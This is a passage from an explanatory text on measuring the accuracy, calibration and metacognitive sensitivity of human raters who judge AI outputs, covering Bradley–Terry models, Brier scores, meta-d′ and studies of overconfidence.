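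Without a tie option, undecided raters have to guess. *The difference model with guessing explains interval bias* (2010) shows that such guesses can account for an apparent position bias. Mia, for example, may favor the first answer only when she can't tell which answer is better. Giving her a tie option would help distinguish this from a general preference for the first answer.

A graded scale can also show which choices are unreliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and ten of them repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When they had first marked an answer "slightly better", they preferred it again in only 17 of 29 comparisons, which is not clearly better than chance. A forced choice would record these slight preferences the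 same way as strong ones.

### The Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of paired comparisons in 1927 that has the same structure as the forced-choice formula. Each output has an average quality, q, and the rater's impression of it varies around that average with standard deviation σ. The probability that she prefers output A to output B is:

P(A over B) = Φ((q_A − q_B) / (√2 σ))

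Sensitivity, d′, is the quality gap divided by σ, so it expresses the gap in units of the rater's own noise. The quality gap and the noise cannot be estimated separately from choices alone, because doubling both leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 replaces the normal curve with a logistic one:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r is an output's score, and the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. The same rule turns reward-model scores into predicted choices. Bradley–Terry makes almost the same predictions as Thurstone's model. A d′ of 1 under Thurstone's model and a score gap of about 1.15 under Bradley–Terry both give A a 76% chance of winning. Doubling both gaps gives 92% under Thurstone's model and 91% under Bradley–Terry.

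Analysts can add terms for position bias and ties. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of where people prefer advertisements to appear in chatbot answers, uses this version:

P(A over B) = v_A e^δ / (v_A e^δ + v_B + ν √(v_A v_B e^δ))

Each v is an option's strength, equal to e^r in the simpler model. The term δ is the advantage A gains from the order of presentation, and ν measures how readily raters declare a tie. When both are zero, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

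A fitted Bradley–Terry score depends on how noisy the raters are, and pooling their labels hides differences between them. Suppose an expert prefers model A's answers to model B's 94% of the time, while a second rater chooses at random. If they supply equal numbers of labels, A wins 72% of the comparisons, the same result as if both raters preferred A 72% of the time.

Leaderboards usually scale Bradley–Terry scores so that a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes (*RSI Arena*, 2026). On that scale, the expert's labels alone would put A 478 points ahead of B, but the pooled labels put it only 164 points ahead. Adding insensitive raters makes models look closer together than they are. A gap that grows from one year to the next could therefore mean that the models differ more or that the raters have improved.

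Adding a third model, C, can reveal the problem. Suppose the expert also prefers B to C 94% of the time, so that B wins 72% of the pooled votes against C. Bradley–Terry adds the two score gaps and predicts that A will beat C 87% of the time. But A can't win more than 75% of the pooled votes, because half of them are coin tosses.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that one score per model does not explain every comparison in Chatbot Arena votes. This may be because voters differ, or because similarity between models affects each voter's judgement, but the votes are not enough to separate the two explanations.

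Some rating methods account for who is voting. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) adjusts each model's score for the rater's age, ethnicity and political group. This allows for differences in taste between groups, but not for some raters being noisier than others. Modelling that difference requires a reliability term for each rater. Tang and colleagues note that am-ELO, a newer rating method, includes one.

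### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose two raters are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent. With only two options, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If the raters are right more often than wrong, this can be rearranged to give:

p = ½ + √((agreement − ½) / 2)

If two raters are equally accurate, make errors independently and do better than chance, an agreement rate of 73% implies that each is right about 84% of the time. The better-than-chance condition is needed because two raters who were each right only 16% of the time would also agree on 73% of pairs.

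If the raters have different accuracies, p₁ and p₂, they agree with probability ½ + 2(p₁ − ½)(p₂ − ½). When one rater is an expert who is always right, the agreement rate equals the other's accuracy.

The table applies the equal-accuracy formula to four published rates. The first two come from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT and on summaries. The third is from *Search Arena* (2025), which collected over 12,000 votes on AI search tools and had three experts check a sample of 100. The fourth is from *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), in which people chose the more persuasive of two arguments.

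| Raters compared | Agreement | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's training labelers | 72.6% | 84% |
| OpenAI researchers judging summaries | 73% | 84% |
| Experts and users of AI search tools, ties excluded | 68% | 80% |
| People judging persuasiveness | 56.0% | 67% |

The figures in the last column are too high if some pairs are harder than others. Suppose every rater gets the obvious pairs right and guesses at random on the rest. If 46% of pairs are obvious, two raters will agree on 73% of all pairs, but each will be right on only 73%. If the raters are equally accurate and there is no pair they get wrong more often than right, 73% agreement is compatible with any average accuracy from 73% to 84%.

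The search figure is also uncertain because the sample was small. If it contained 100 independent comparisons, the 95% interval for agreement is about 59% to 77%, which the formula converts to an accuracy of 71% to 87%. If the experts were always right, the users' accuracy would be 68% rather than 80%.

For questions of taste, Liu and colleagues instead treat p as the share of a population that prefers one answer to the other. If people split 84 to 16 on every pair, two raters drawn at random from that population will agree 73% of the time even if neither makes a mistake. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, object to training AI judges on single labels partly because one label cannot distinguish an even split from a split of 80 to 20. The 67% for persuasiveness may reflect differences in taste as well as errors.

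The inference fails if the raters share a bias. Suppose both always pick the longer answer. They will agree on every pair, so the formula gives an accuracy of 100%. But if the longer answer is better only half the time, their actual accuracy is 50%, which is chance.

Even a partial bias can make raters agree as often as accurate raters do. Two raters who each pick the longer answer 84% of the time, and otherwise cannot tell good from bad, will agree on 73% of pairs, the same rate as two raters who are each right 84% of the time. Researchers can estimate each rater's accuracy separately by comparing three or more raters, but only if the raters' errors are not linked by a shared bias like this one.

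Length alone probably does not explain agreement rates as high as 73%. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which compares human and AI judges, people chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time. If that preference were the same on every pair and were all that raters shared, two raters would agree on only 52% of pairs. But raters may share other preferences, and a stronger preference for longer answers on some pairs would raise the 52% figure.

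In *TaP* (2025), AI annotators agreed with each other on more than 90% of a sample of 300 pairs, well above the rate for human annotators. The two-option formula does not apply directly to this figure because the annotators could also declare a tie. The higher agreement does not show that the AI annotators were more accurate, since they may have shared more biases than the human annotators did. In *PRIMEAPE*, ten of the twelve AI judges chose the longer answer more often than people did on the same comparisons.

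## Measuring how well raters' confidence tracks their accuracy

If raters know when they are likely to be wrong, a manager can recheck only the verdicts they were unsure about. To test this, an evaluator asks for a confidence rating with every verdict and compares confidence with accuracy on items whose answers are known. Calibration (whether stated confidence matches accuracy) and metacognitive sensitivity (whether confidence is higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones) need separate measures.

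Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, list several other names for metacognitive sensitivity, including "type 2 sensitivity", "discrimination" and "reliability". "Type 1" or "first-order" refers to judging the item, and "type 2" or "second-order" to judging one's own verdict.

### Confidence in the output and confidence in the verdict

A researcher can ask raters how likely an output is to be correct or how likely their own verdict is to be right, but these questions measure different things. A reviewer who thinks an output has a 10% chance of being correct will flag it as incorrect, and she should be 90% confident in that verdict. An analyst who reads the 10% as her confidence in the verdict will wrongly treat it as a guess.

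Ratings of the output give ordinary sensitivity and its ROC curve. Measuring metacognitive sensitivity requires raters' confidence in their verdicts, sorted by whether each verdict was right. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making*, warn that both analyses produce an "area under the curve" but that the two areas measure different things.

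Rater A's four grades from earlier, which ran from "surely flawed" to "surely sound", can supply both. Each grade implies a verdict and a level of confidence in it:

| Rater A's confidence | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 82 | 20 | 80% |
| Unsure | 58 | 40 | 59% |

The rater's grades separate flawed outputs from sound ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.75 when straight lines join the points. Her confidence separates her correct judgments from her incorrect ones with an area of only 0.63.

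The two questions are the same for a reviewer like Ana, who approves everything, because her confidence in an approval is how likely she thinks the output is to be sound. If she is less confident about the flawed outputs, she can tell them from the sound ones to some extent, even though her verdicts don't show it. Her confidence ratings are therefore worth collecting before concluding that she performs at chance.

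### Calibration curves and calibration error

To draw a calibration curve, an analyst groups verdicts by stated confidence, calculates the share of correct verdicts in each group, and plots that share against the confidence. A perfectly calibrated rater's points fall on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, which Fleming and Lau describe as the typical finding. This method works only if raters state their confidence as a probability, because a rating such as "4 out of 5" can't be compared directly with the share of correct verdicts.

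Suppose Rater A says 90% when she is sure and 50% when she is not. She is right 80% of the time at the higher level and 59% at the lower one, so she is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second. The simplest measure of overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy. Her mean confidence is 70.4% and her accuracy is 70%, a difference of only 0.4 points, because her overconfidence and underconfidence nearly cancel.

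Expected calibration error prevents the cancelling by ignoring the direction of each group's error:

expected calibration error = Σ (Nⱼ / N) × |fⱼ − aⱼ|

Nⱼ is the number of verdicts in group j, N is the total number of verdicts, fⱼ is the group's mean stated confidence, and aⱼ is the share of the group's verdicts that were right. For Rater A, the result is 9.4 points.

The result depends on how wide the groups are. Errors can again cancel within wide groups, while narrow groups contain so few verdicts that chance inflates the total. If a perfectly calibrated rater gives ten verdicts at 70% confidence, the share she gets right will differ from 70% by about 11 points on average. With 100 verdicts, the average difference is still nearly 4 points. A rater with a short record will therefore tend to look worse calibrated than an equally well-calibrated rater with a long one.

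### The Brier score

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = mean of (f − o)²

The Brier score is the average of (f − o)² over a rater's verdicts, where f is the stated confidence and o is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. When Rater A says 90%, a right verdict scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. When she says 50%, either verdict scores 0.25. Her average score is 0.208.

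The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = a(1 − a) + Σ (Nⱼ / N)(fⱼ − aⱼ)² − Σ (Nⱼ / N)(aⱼ − a)²

The first part depends only on overall accuracy, a, and is largest at 50%. The middle part is the penalty for poor calibration. The last, called resolution, is subtracted, and is larger when confidence levels better separate more accurate verdicts from less accurate ones. Rater A's parts are 0.210, 0.009 and 0.011. A colleague who was also right 70% of the time and always said 70% would score 0.210, so poor calibration has cancelled most of Rater A's gain from informative confidence.

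Fleming and Lau describe resolution as the variance of the rater's probability ratings, but their formula measures how much accuracy varies between groups of judgments with different ratings. If a rater chooses between 50% and 100% at random, the ratings vary widely, but resolution is zero apart from chance differences in accuracy between the two groups.

Their own example shows why the parts need to be examined separately. A quiz-taker is right 60% of the time, and she reports 90% confidence when she is right and 80% when she is wrong. Her confidence perfectly separates her right answers from her wrong ones, so her resolution is 0.24, the highest possible at that accuracy. Yet her Brier score is 0.262, worse than the 0.24 she would get by saying 60% every time. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives a more extreme case, someone who says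 100% when right and 99% when wrong.

A manager could still make excellent use of either person after checking a sample with known answers to learn what the lower number meant. Li and Steyvers note that developers can often correct an AI model's calibration after training by fitting a curve that converts its stated confidence into more realistic values. Metacognitive sensitivity is harder to improve, because no such conversion can separate right from wrong verdicts given with the same confidence.

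### Two raters at chance

Nora and Omar judge a set of outputs, half of which are flawed, and each gets half the verdicts right. Nora always says she is 50% confident, while Omar always says he is 80% confident.

| | Nora | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Stated confidence | 50% | 80% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 30 points |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0 |
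| Area under second-order ROC curve | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Omar's penalty is 0.04 on the half of his verdicts that are right and 0.64 on the half that are wrong, which averages 0.34. Nora's confidence, like Ana's constant 95%, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in choosing which verdicts to recheck. Omar's doesn't help either, and it would also lead a manager who trusted it to expect 80 correct labels in every 100. Recalibrating Omar would lower his stated confidence to 50%, the same as Nora's.

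Nora has a better Brier score than some raters who are much more useful. A rater who is right 70% of the time but always reports 98% confidence scores 0.288. Unlike Nora's, this rater's verdicts contain information about the outputs, so a manager who hired by Brier score would wrongly choose Nora.

### Asking for confidence and paying for it

Raters have to report their confidence in each verdict. Fleming and Lau point out that a single question such as "How good are you at this, from 1 to 10?" cannot distinguish raters who are reluctant to admit a weakness from those who are unaware of it.

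When raters choose between two outputs, a confidence scale from 50% to 100% is usually enough, since a rater who thinks her choice is probably wrong should switch to the other one. When raters decide whether to approve an output and one kind of error is worse than the other, the scale should start at zero. For example, a reviewer told to flag anything with a 20% chance of a serious flaw will often flag outputs she believes are sound, and she can't honestly report her confidence in those flags on a scale that starts at 50%.

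A finer scale helps only if raters use its extra points. Servajean and Servajean found that the language model Mistral-Medium-2508 used essentially two points of a five-point scale on one task. Two broad levels can still reveal metacognitive sensitivity, but they give a very coarse calibration curve.

Payment affects honesty too. Raters who suspect that confident people get more work have a reason to exaggerate. Under a proper scoring rule, a rater maximises her expected pay by reporting the probability she actually believes. The Brier score is one such rule if the employer starts from a fixed sum and makes deductions in proportion to the squared error. Suppose a rater believes her verdict has probability p of being right and reports r. Her expected deduction is:

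p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

Only the last term depends on what she reports, and it is smallest when r equals p.

Deducting the plain difference between reported confidence and the outcome, instead of its square, rewards exaggeration. A rater who believes 60% and reports 60% would expect to lose 0.48 of the maximum deduction, but only 0.40 if she reported 100%. A bonus for confident right verdicts, with no penalty for confident wrong ones, also rewards exaggeration. If pay depends on calibration alone, a rater who knows she is right about 70% of the time can report 70% for every verdict and collect full pay, even though her reports don't show which verdicts are more likely to be right.

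The Brier rule also has weaknesses. It assumes that raters care only about their average pay, but a cautious rater may shade her confidence towards 50%, where the deduction is the same whether she is right or wrong. If the scale starts at zero, a rater who knows the correct answer can also give the wrong verdict with 0% confidence and face no deduction, so the employer has to reward correct verdicts separately.

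One way to keep cautious raters from misstating their confidence is to reward them with chances of winning a fixed prize. The rater states her confidence as a percentage, and a computer then draws a percentage at random. If the draw is higher than her stated confidence, she enters a lottery with the drawn percentage as her chance of winning. Otherwise, she wins if her verdict is right. Stating her true confidence always gets her the better of the two chances, however much she dislikes risk. Asking raters to bet money on their verdicts doesn't solve the problem, because people who hate losing will bet little even when they feel sure.

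### The second-order ROC curve

The second-order hit rate is the share of a rater's right verdicts given with high confidence. For Rater A, it is 82 of 140, or 59%. The second-order false-alarm rate is the share of wrong verdicts given with high confidence. For Rater A, it is 20 of 60, or 33%. When raters use several confidence levels, the analyst builds a curve from these rates in the same way as an ordinary ROC curve. The area under this curve is the probability that a rater gave a randomly chosen right verdict with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half.

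Researchers have also used correlations between confidence and accuracy. These depend on how readily a rater reports high confidence, so two raters who are equally good at recognising their mistakes can get different correlations if one reports high confidence more often.

Putting the second-order rates into the ordinary d′ formula does not solve the problem either, because the formula assumes two bell curves of equal width. The evidence behind correct flags comes only from the part of the flawed-output curve beyond the rater's threshold, so its distribution is a bell curve with one side cut off.

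The area under the second-order curve avoids that assumption but still depends on how well the rater does the first task. The table shows an ideal rater who has a neutral threshold and is sure whenever the evidence lies more than one standard deviation from that threshold. The rates in the bottom row come from a worked example in Maniscalco and Lau (2014), *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*. The same formulas give the other two rows.

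| d′ | Right verdicts marked sure | Wrong verdicts marked sure | Second-order area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 32% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 45% | 22% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 59% | 14% | 0.73 |

The rater uses her evidence equally well in every row. Her confidence becomes more informative only because the flawed and sound outputs look more different to her. When d′ is zero, she is right only by chance, and nothing in the evidence distinguishes her right verdicts from her mistakes.

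### Meta-d′ and M-ratio

*A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2012) introduced meta-d′ to deal with this dependence. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal rater would need to produce the real rater's confidence ratings. The calculation has four steps.

1. Calculate d′ and c from the verdicts alone. Rater A's are 1.05 and 0.
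2. Calculate the second-order rates separately for flags and approvals. Rater A was sure of 41 of her 70 right flags and 10 of her 30 wrong ones. Her approvals happen to give the same numbers.
3. Work out what an ideal rater would do. She is sure of a flag when the evidence exceeds a second threshold, k, which is higher than c. If her sensitivity is D, then:

   share of right flags marked sure = Φ(D/2 − k) / Φ(D/2 − c)

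   share of wrong flags marked sure = Φ(−D/2 − k) / Φ(−D/2 − c)

Approvals have mirror-image formulas, with their own threshold on the other side of c.
4. Adjust D and the confidence thresholds until the predicted rates match the observed ones as closely as possible. The best-fitting D is meta-d′.

For Rater A, a D of about 1.06 and a k of about 0.75 reproduce her 59% and 33%. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio, which is about 1 for her, so she uses nearly all the evidence behind her verdicts when she rates her confidence.

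Rater D gives as many right verdicts and as many wrong ones as Rater A, and she is also sure of 102 of them. But 76 of her sure verdicts are right and 26 are wrong, which gives a meta-d′ of about 0.46 and an M-ratio of 0.44. A manager who rechecks the 98 verdicts each rater was unsure of will find 40 of Rater A's 60 mistakes and 34 of Rater D's. Rechecking 98 of either rater's verdicts at random would find about 29.

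Treating flags and approvals separately matters because a rater may need stronger evidence to feel sure of one than of the other. In an example from Maniscalco and Lau's 2014 chapter, making the two confidence thresholds unequal lowers the pooled second-order hit rate from 59% to 54%, while the false-alarm rate stays at 14%. A pooled curve would therefore make the rater look less aware of her own mistakes, even though her d′ is unchanged.

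Analysts can also fit meta-d′ to approvals alone, which is useful when wrong approvals are the more serious mistake. Differences in meta-d′ between approvals and flags are hard to interpret because they may mean that a rater's confidence tracks her accuracy better for flags, or only that flawed outputs vary more than sound ones. Maniscalco, in *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, recommends assuming equal variances unless the researcher has measured the ordinary ROC curve without using confidence ratings, for example by varying the payoffs.

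When a rater is biased, the analyst also has to decide how c should change with D, and software can differ on this. Landy describes holding the likelihood ratio β fixed, while one of Maniscalco's fitting functions uses c′, which is c divided by d′. The choice makes no difference for a neutral rater like A, but it can for someone who approves nearly everything.

### How well the measures hold up

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on six large datasets from simple visual tasks. A measure that captures only how well people judge their own verdicts should not change when the stimuli become easier to tell apart. However, easier stimuli raised meta-d′ by about 2.5 standard deviations and the second-order area by about 2.3. M-ratio fell by only about 0.2. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ overcorrected, producing a measure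 that fell by about 0.6.

Later evidence shows that confidence bias does affect meta-d′, which Fleming and Lau had called robust to it. When Rahnev recoded the same people's ratings to be more confident, meta-d′ rose by 0.44 standard deviations and M-ratio by 0.27. A rater who reports higher confidence may therefore score somewhat higher than a less confident one with the same self-knowledge. Rahnev still considers M-ratio a good default because no other measure was clearly better overall.

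Low reliability is a larger obstacle to ranking individual raters. When Rahnev calculated each measure from two halves of the same person's data, the halves agreed poorly with 50 trials and well with 100 or more. Agreement between different days was much worse. M-ratio's day-to-day reliability was only 0.42 even with 400 trials, although that figure comes from a single experiment. A person's average confidence was more stable, with a day-to-day reliability above 0.86.

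An M-ratio below 1 also does not prove that a rater fails to use some of the evidence. Rahnev warns that drifting confidence thresholds can lower the ratio and that mixing easy and hard items can inflate it. Most batches of AI outputs mix obvious errors with subtle ones.

M-ratio is least reliable for raters close to chance, because its denominator, d′, is close to zero. Suppose a rater with no sensitivity judges 100 flawed and 100 sound outputs. Her measured d′ has a standard error of about 0.18, so it could easily be 0.05, 0.3 or −0.1. If her meta-d′ were 0.2, her M-ratio would be 4, 0.67 or −2. Fleming and Lau suggest taking logarithms to reduce the effect of extreme ratios, but this doesn't work when the ratio is zero or negative.

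Rahnev advises using tasks on which d′ is above 1, or accuracy above about 69%. He also excluded participants who were right less than 60% of the time, or who gave the same verdict or the same confidence on more than 85% of trials. Ana, Nora and Omar would have been excluded, so the comparison offers little guidance on raters like them. If a rater may be performing at chance, it is safer to report d′ and meta-d′ separately, each with its margin of error, and to compare how often she is right at high and low confidence. A meta-d′ of zero means that her confidence does not distinguish her right verdicts from her wrong ones. A negative value means that she tends to be more confident when she is wrong, as *Contested science* explains in applying the measure to people's interpretations of evidence.

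### Blind insight

*Blind Insight* (Scott, Dienes and colleagues, 2014) reported people who had informative confidence despite having no sensitivity, which the standard model rules out. The study pooled eight experiments in which 450 students memorised strings of letters that followed a set of undisclosed rules. The students then saw new strings, half of which obeyed the rules. They judged whether each string did and rated their confidence from 50 to 100.

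To avoid picking people who were merely unlucky and would probably do better on later trials, the researchers selected participants who were at or below chance on the first three-quarters of the test and analysed only the last quarter. That left 33 people with usable data. Their average d′ in the last quarter was −0.06 (95% interval −0.29 to 0.18). Yet they were right on 50% of judgements made with some confidence and only 42% of those they called guesses. Their average meta-d′ was 1.10 (standard error 0.43). Dividing average meta-d′ by average d′ would give a meaningless M-ratio of about −18.

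Scott and colleagues found in simulations that neither unequal variances nor a drifting threshold was likely to have produced the result. Accidental key presses did not explain the result either, because they would have raised the accuracy of the confident judgements well above 50%. The researchers suggest that people may have registered some of their errors without being able to use that information in the original judgement.

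The evidence is thin, because only 33 people took part, each made about 15 judgements, and the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.03). But something similar could happen with AI outputs for a more ordinary reason. A rater might be right about 80% of familiar material and only 20% of material that misleads her, which puts her at chance overall if she sees equal amounts of each. Her confidence will still be informative if the misleading material makes her uneasy, but if it reassures her, she will be most confident where she is most often wrong.

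A d′ of zero therefore does not prove that a rater's confidence is worthless, and any confidence ratings a manager has collected are worth checking. But these experiments give no reason to trust a chance-level rater who feels sure. The students' confident judgements were right half the time. The useful information was in their guesses, which were wrong often enough that reversing them would have raised accuracy to 58%.

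## Why raters can be confident without being able to tell

Many real people are like Omar, the invented rater who was right half the time but always 80% confident. Psychologists documented such overconfidence decades before people began rating chatbots, and later experiments with AI outputs help explain where it comes from.

### Confidence on near-impossible tasks

In the 1970s Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people two tasks chosen to be extremely difficult. In one, people looked at 12 children's drawings and decided whether each came from Europe or Asia. In the other, they studied market reports on 12 stocks and predicted whether each price would rise or fall over the next three weeks. They also stated how likely each answer was to be right. The accuracy figures below come from *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), and the confidence figures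 come from *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* (Plous).

| Task | Correct | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Children's drawings | 53% | 68% |
| Stock prices | 47% | 65% |

Lichtenstein and colleagues saw "no evidence of calibration at all" in either task.

Signal detection theory offers a simple way to produce figures like these. When the two kinds of item are equally common, an ideal rater's confidence depends on how far the evidence lies from the neutral threshold, x, and on her sensitivity:

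confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−d′x))

With a d′ of 1, evidence one standard deviation from the threshold justifies 73% confidence. Now suppose a rater's true d′ is zero, but she assumes it is 1. Some drawings will still strike her as more European than others, and she will take each impression as evidence. She will be right half the time, but her mean confidence will be about 67%. If she assumes a d′ of 2, her mean confidence will be about 78%. This is only an illustration, because nobody measured what the participants assumed about their own ability, but it shows how a rater can reason sensibly from her impressions and still be overconfident if she overestimates how informative they are.

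A little knowledge reduces this overconfidence. In another of the experiments, people studied ten samples of handwriting and then judged whether similar samples were European or American. Those who had studied correctly labeled samples got 71% right and were much better calibrated than those who had studied unlabeled samples, who got 51% right.

Across 16 such experiments, average accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The two were closely correlated (0.91), so a manager could use a group's average confidence to guess which of two tasks is harder. But an average confidence of 65% or 70% could easily come from people who are performing at chance.

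Psychology graduate students were no better calibrated on psychology questions than on general knowledge questions, and they got 76% right on both. This suggests that expertise makes people's confidence more trustworthy only to the extent that it makes them right more often.

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) give typical results in which people are right about 75% of the time when they say they are 90% sure, and wrong about 20% of the time when they say they are certain. This overconfidence is apparently sincere. Plous describes an experiment that invited 19 people to bet on answers they had given odds of at least 50 to 1 of being right. Thirteen accepted, and all of them would have lost money if the experimenters had collected. They were wrong on 12% of these answers, while odds of 50 to 1 imply an error rate of about 2%.

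Reading more can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. In a 1965 experiment that Plous describes, Stuart Oskamp gave 32 psychologists and students a case study in four parts and asked the same five-option questions after each part. After the first part, they were right 26% of the time, slightly above the 20% expected by chance, and their mean confidence was 33%. Their confidence rose with each part, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. By the end, more than 90% were overconfident.

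Prior beliefs can also make raters confident. Plous and Philip Zimbardo gave magazine readers descriptions of ten actions, with the countries' names removed, and asked whether the United States or the Soviet Union had carried out each one. The 3,500 respondents averaged 4.9 correct answers, and the most confident averaged 5.1. The most confident respondents were twice as likely as less confident ones to want higher defence spending, so confidence was more closely related to politics than to accuracy.

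Plous cites evidence that weather forecasters, expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers show little or no overconfidence, and all of them regularly find out whether they were right. A rater who never learns which of her approvals were mistakes doesn't get this chance to learn how reliable her judgments are.

### When most people are misled in the same way

Sometimes the available evidence suggests the wrong answer. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. They call such questions "deceptive" and warn that a test with only a few questions may contain too many of them by chance.

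The psychologist Asher Koriat argues that people feel confident when most of the considerations that come to mind support the same answer. This consistency is a useful guide to accuracy only if those considerations usually support the correct answer. His account helps explain why a misleading question can make people feel sure.

Suppose a rater notices five things about a chatbot's answer, such as its tone, a plausible date and a familiar name. She judges the answer sound or flawed according to what most of them suggest, and her confidence is the share that support her verdict. The answer is flawed but well written, so each of the five independently has an 80% chance of suggesting that it is sound. She will approve it 94% of the time, with an average confidence of 83%. When she correctly flags it, her average confidence will be only 62%.

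She would judge an equally well-written sound answer the same way and with the same confidence. If half the answers are flawed, she will be right half the time and 81% confident on average, much like Omar. Two raters who reason this way but notice things independently will agree on 89% of the answers, even though both have a d′ of zero. A manager couldn't detect the problem from their confidence or their agreement, because both come from how convincing the answers look.

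### Judging a chatbot by its explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of this problem with AI outputs. Its two main experiments had 301 participants, all native English speakers in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some groups judged answers from GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 to multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history. Others judged trivia answers from GPT-4o mini, a small model that the paper calls GPT-4o.

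The researchers also measured each model's own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". Participants never saw these numbers. The table compares the models' confidence with that of participants who read the models' ordinary explanations.

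| Model that answered | Area under ROC curve, people | Area, model's confidence | Calibration error, people | Calibration error, model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.589 | 0.751 | 26.4 points | 10.4 points |
| PaLM 2 | 0.602 | 0.746 | 29.1 points | 15.4 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.592 | 0.781 | 16.5 points | 14.1 points |

Because participants rated the answers rather than their own verdicts, these areas measure ordinary sensitivity. They correspond to a d′ of about 0.32 to 0.37 for participants and about 0.94 to 1.10 for the models. The formula given for the area counts ties as zero. If the analysis used it as printed, it would have understated people's sensitivity, since people often give the same round number to several answers.

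Sensitivity was low because most participants did not know the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, they also chose their own answers after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they agreed with it. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% were not significantly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers on it.

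Participants knew so little about the topics that they had to rely on the explanations, which generally made the answers seem more likely to be right than they were. But the calibration errors are partly due to the choice of questions. The researchers included many on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-4o mini was right on 63% of the trivia questions in the experiment but 85% of the larger sample they came from. A participant with a realistic idea of the model's usual performance could therefore have looked overconfident. The areas under the curve do not depend on the share of correct answers, so they are stronger evidence that people could not tell right answers from wrong ones.

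All three models are old by now, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on questions like these. The exact areas may differ for newer models, since their remaining mistakes could be easier or harder to spot. But a rater who cannot check an answer still has to judge it by how it reads, whichever model wrote it.

### What length and wording do to a rater

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied whether the model said it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and whether it gave a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the statements with no explanation had about nine.

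Participants trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare statements, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, with moderate statistical evidence of no real difference. Longer explanations therefore raised confidence in right and wrong answers alike, which is a shifted threshold in signal detection terms.

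The word "threshold" can mislead here, because raters need not have decided to be more lenient. If length makes every answer look a little sounder, the result is the same as if the rater had demanded more evidence before flagging. What happens to her d′ then depends on which answers are long. Suppose a rater has a d′ of 1 and a neutral threshold, and any long answer looks one standard deviation sounder to her than it would if it were short:

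| Which answers are long | Flawed outputs flagged | Sound outputs flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 31% | 1.00 | 0 |
| All | 31% | 7% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half of each kind | 50% | 19% | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Only the flawed ones | 31% | 31% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Only the sound ones | 69% | 7% | 2.00 | 0.50 |

If all the answers are long, her manager can fix this by telling her to be stricter. If only the flawed ones are long, she does no better than chance, and stricter instructions will not help. If only the sound ones are long, she looks like an excellent rater until she rates a model that writes long wrong answers. She responds to length the same way in all three cases. If most raters do too, adding more raters will not remove the bias.

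Participants were also more confident in an answer when its wording expressed certainty, which helped when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. To estimate the benefit, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements in which the two matched. The area under the curve rose to 0.694 for GPT-3.5, 0.652 for PaLM 2 and 0.689 for GPT-4o mini, equivalent to a d′ of about 0.55 to 0.72. Calibration error fell to 15.0, 22.5 and 11.1 points respectively.

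Participants' sensitivity improved because the model's confidence indicated which of its answers were likely to be correct. But they were no better at judging the content, and their own answers did not become more accurate. If a model has high confidence in a wrong answer, wording that matches that confidence will make the mistake more persuasive.

The estimate is also somewhat optimistic, because no participant saw a full set of matched explanations and the researchers chose the cut-offs for low, medium and high confidence using the same data on which they measured the improvement. The choice of cut-offs does not explain the whole gain, though, since the average area for GPT-3.5 across all the cut-offs they tried was 0.649, up from 0.589 originally. A further experiment with 81 participants gave similar results when the models rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure.

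### Assertive answers and general impressions

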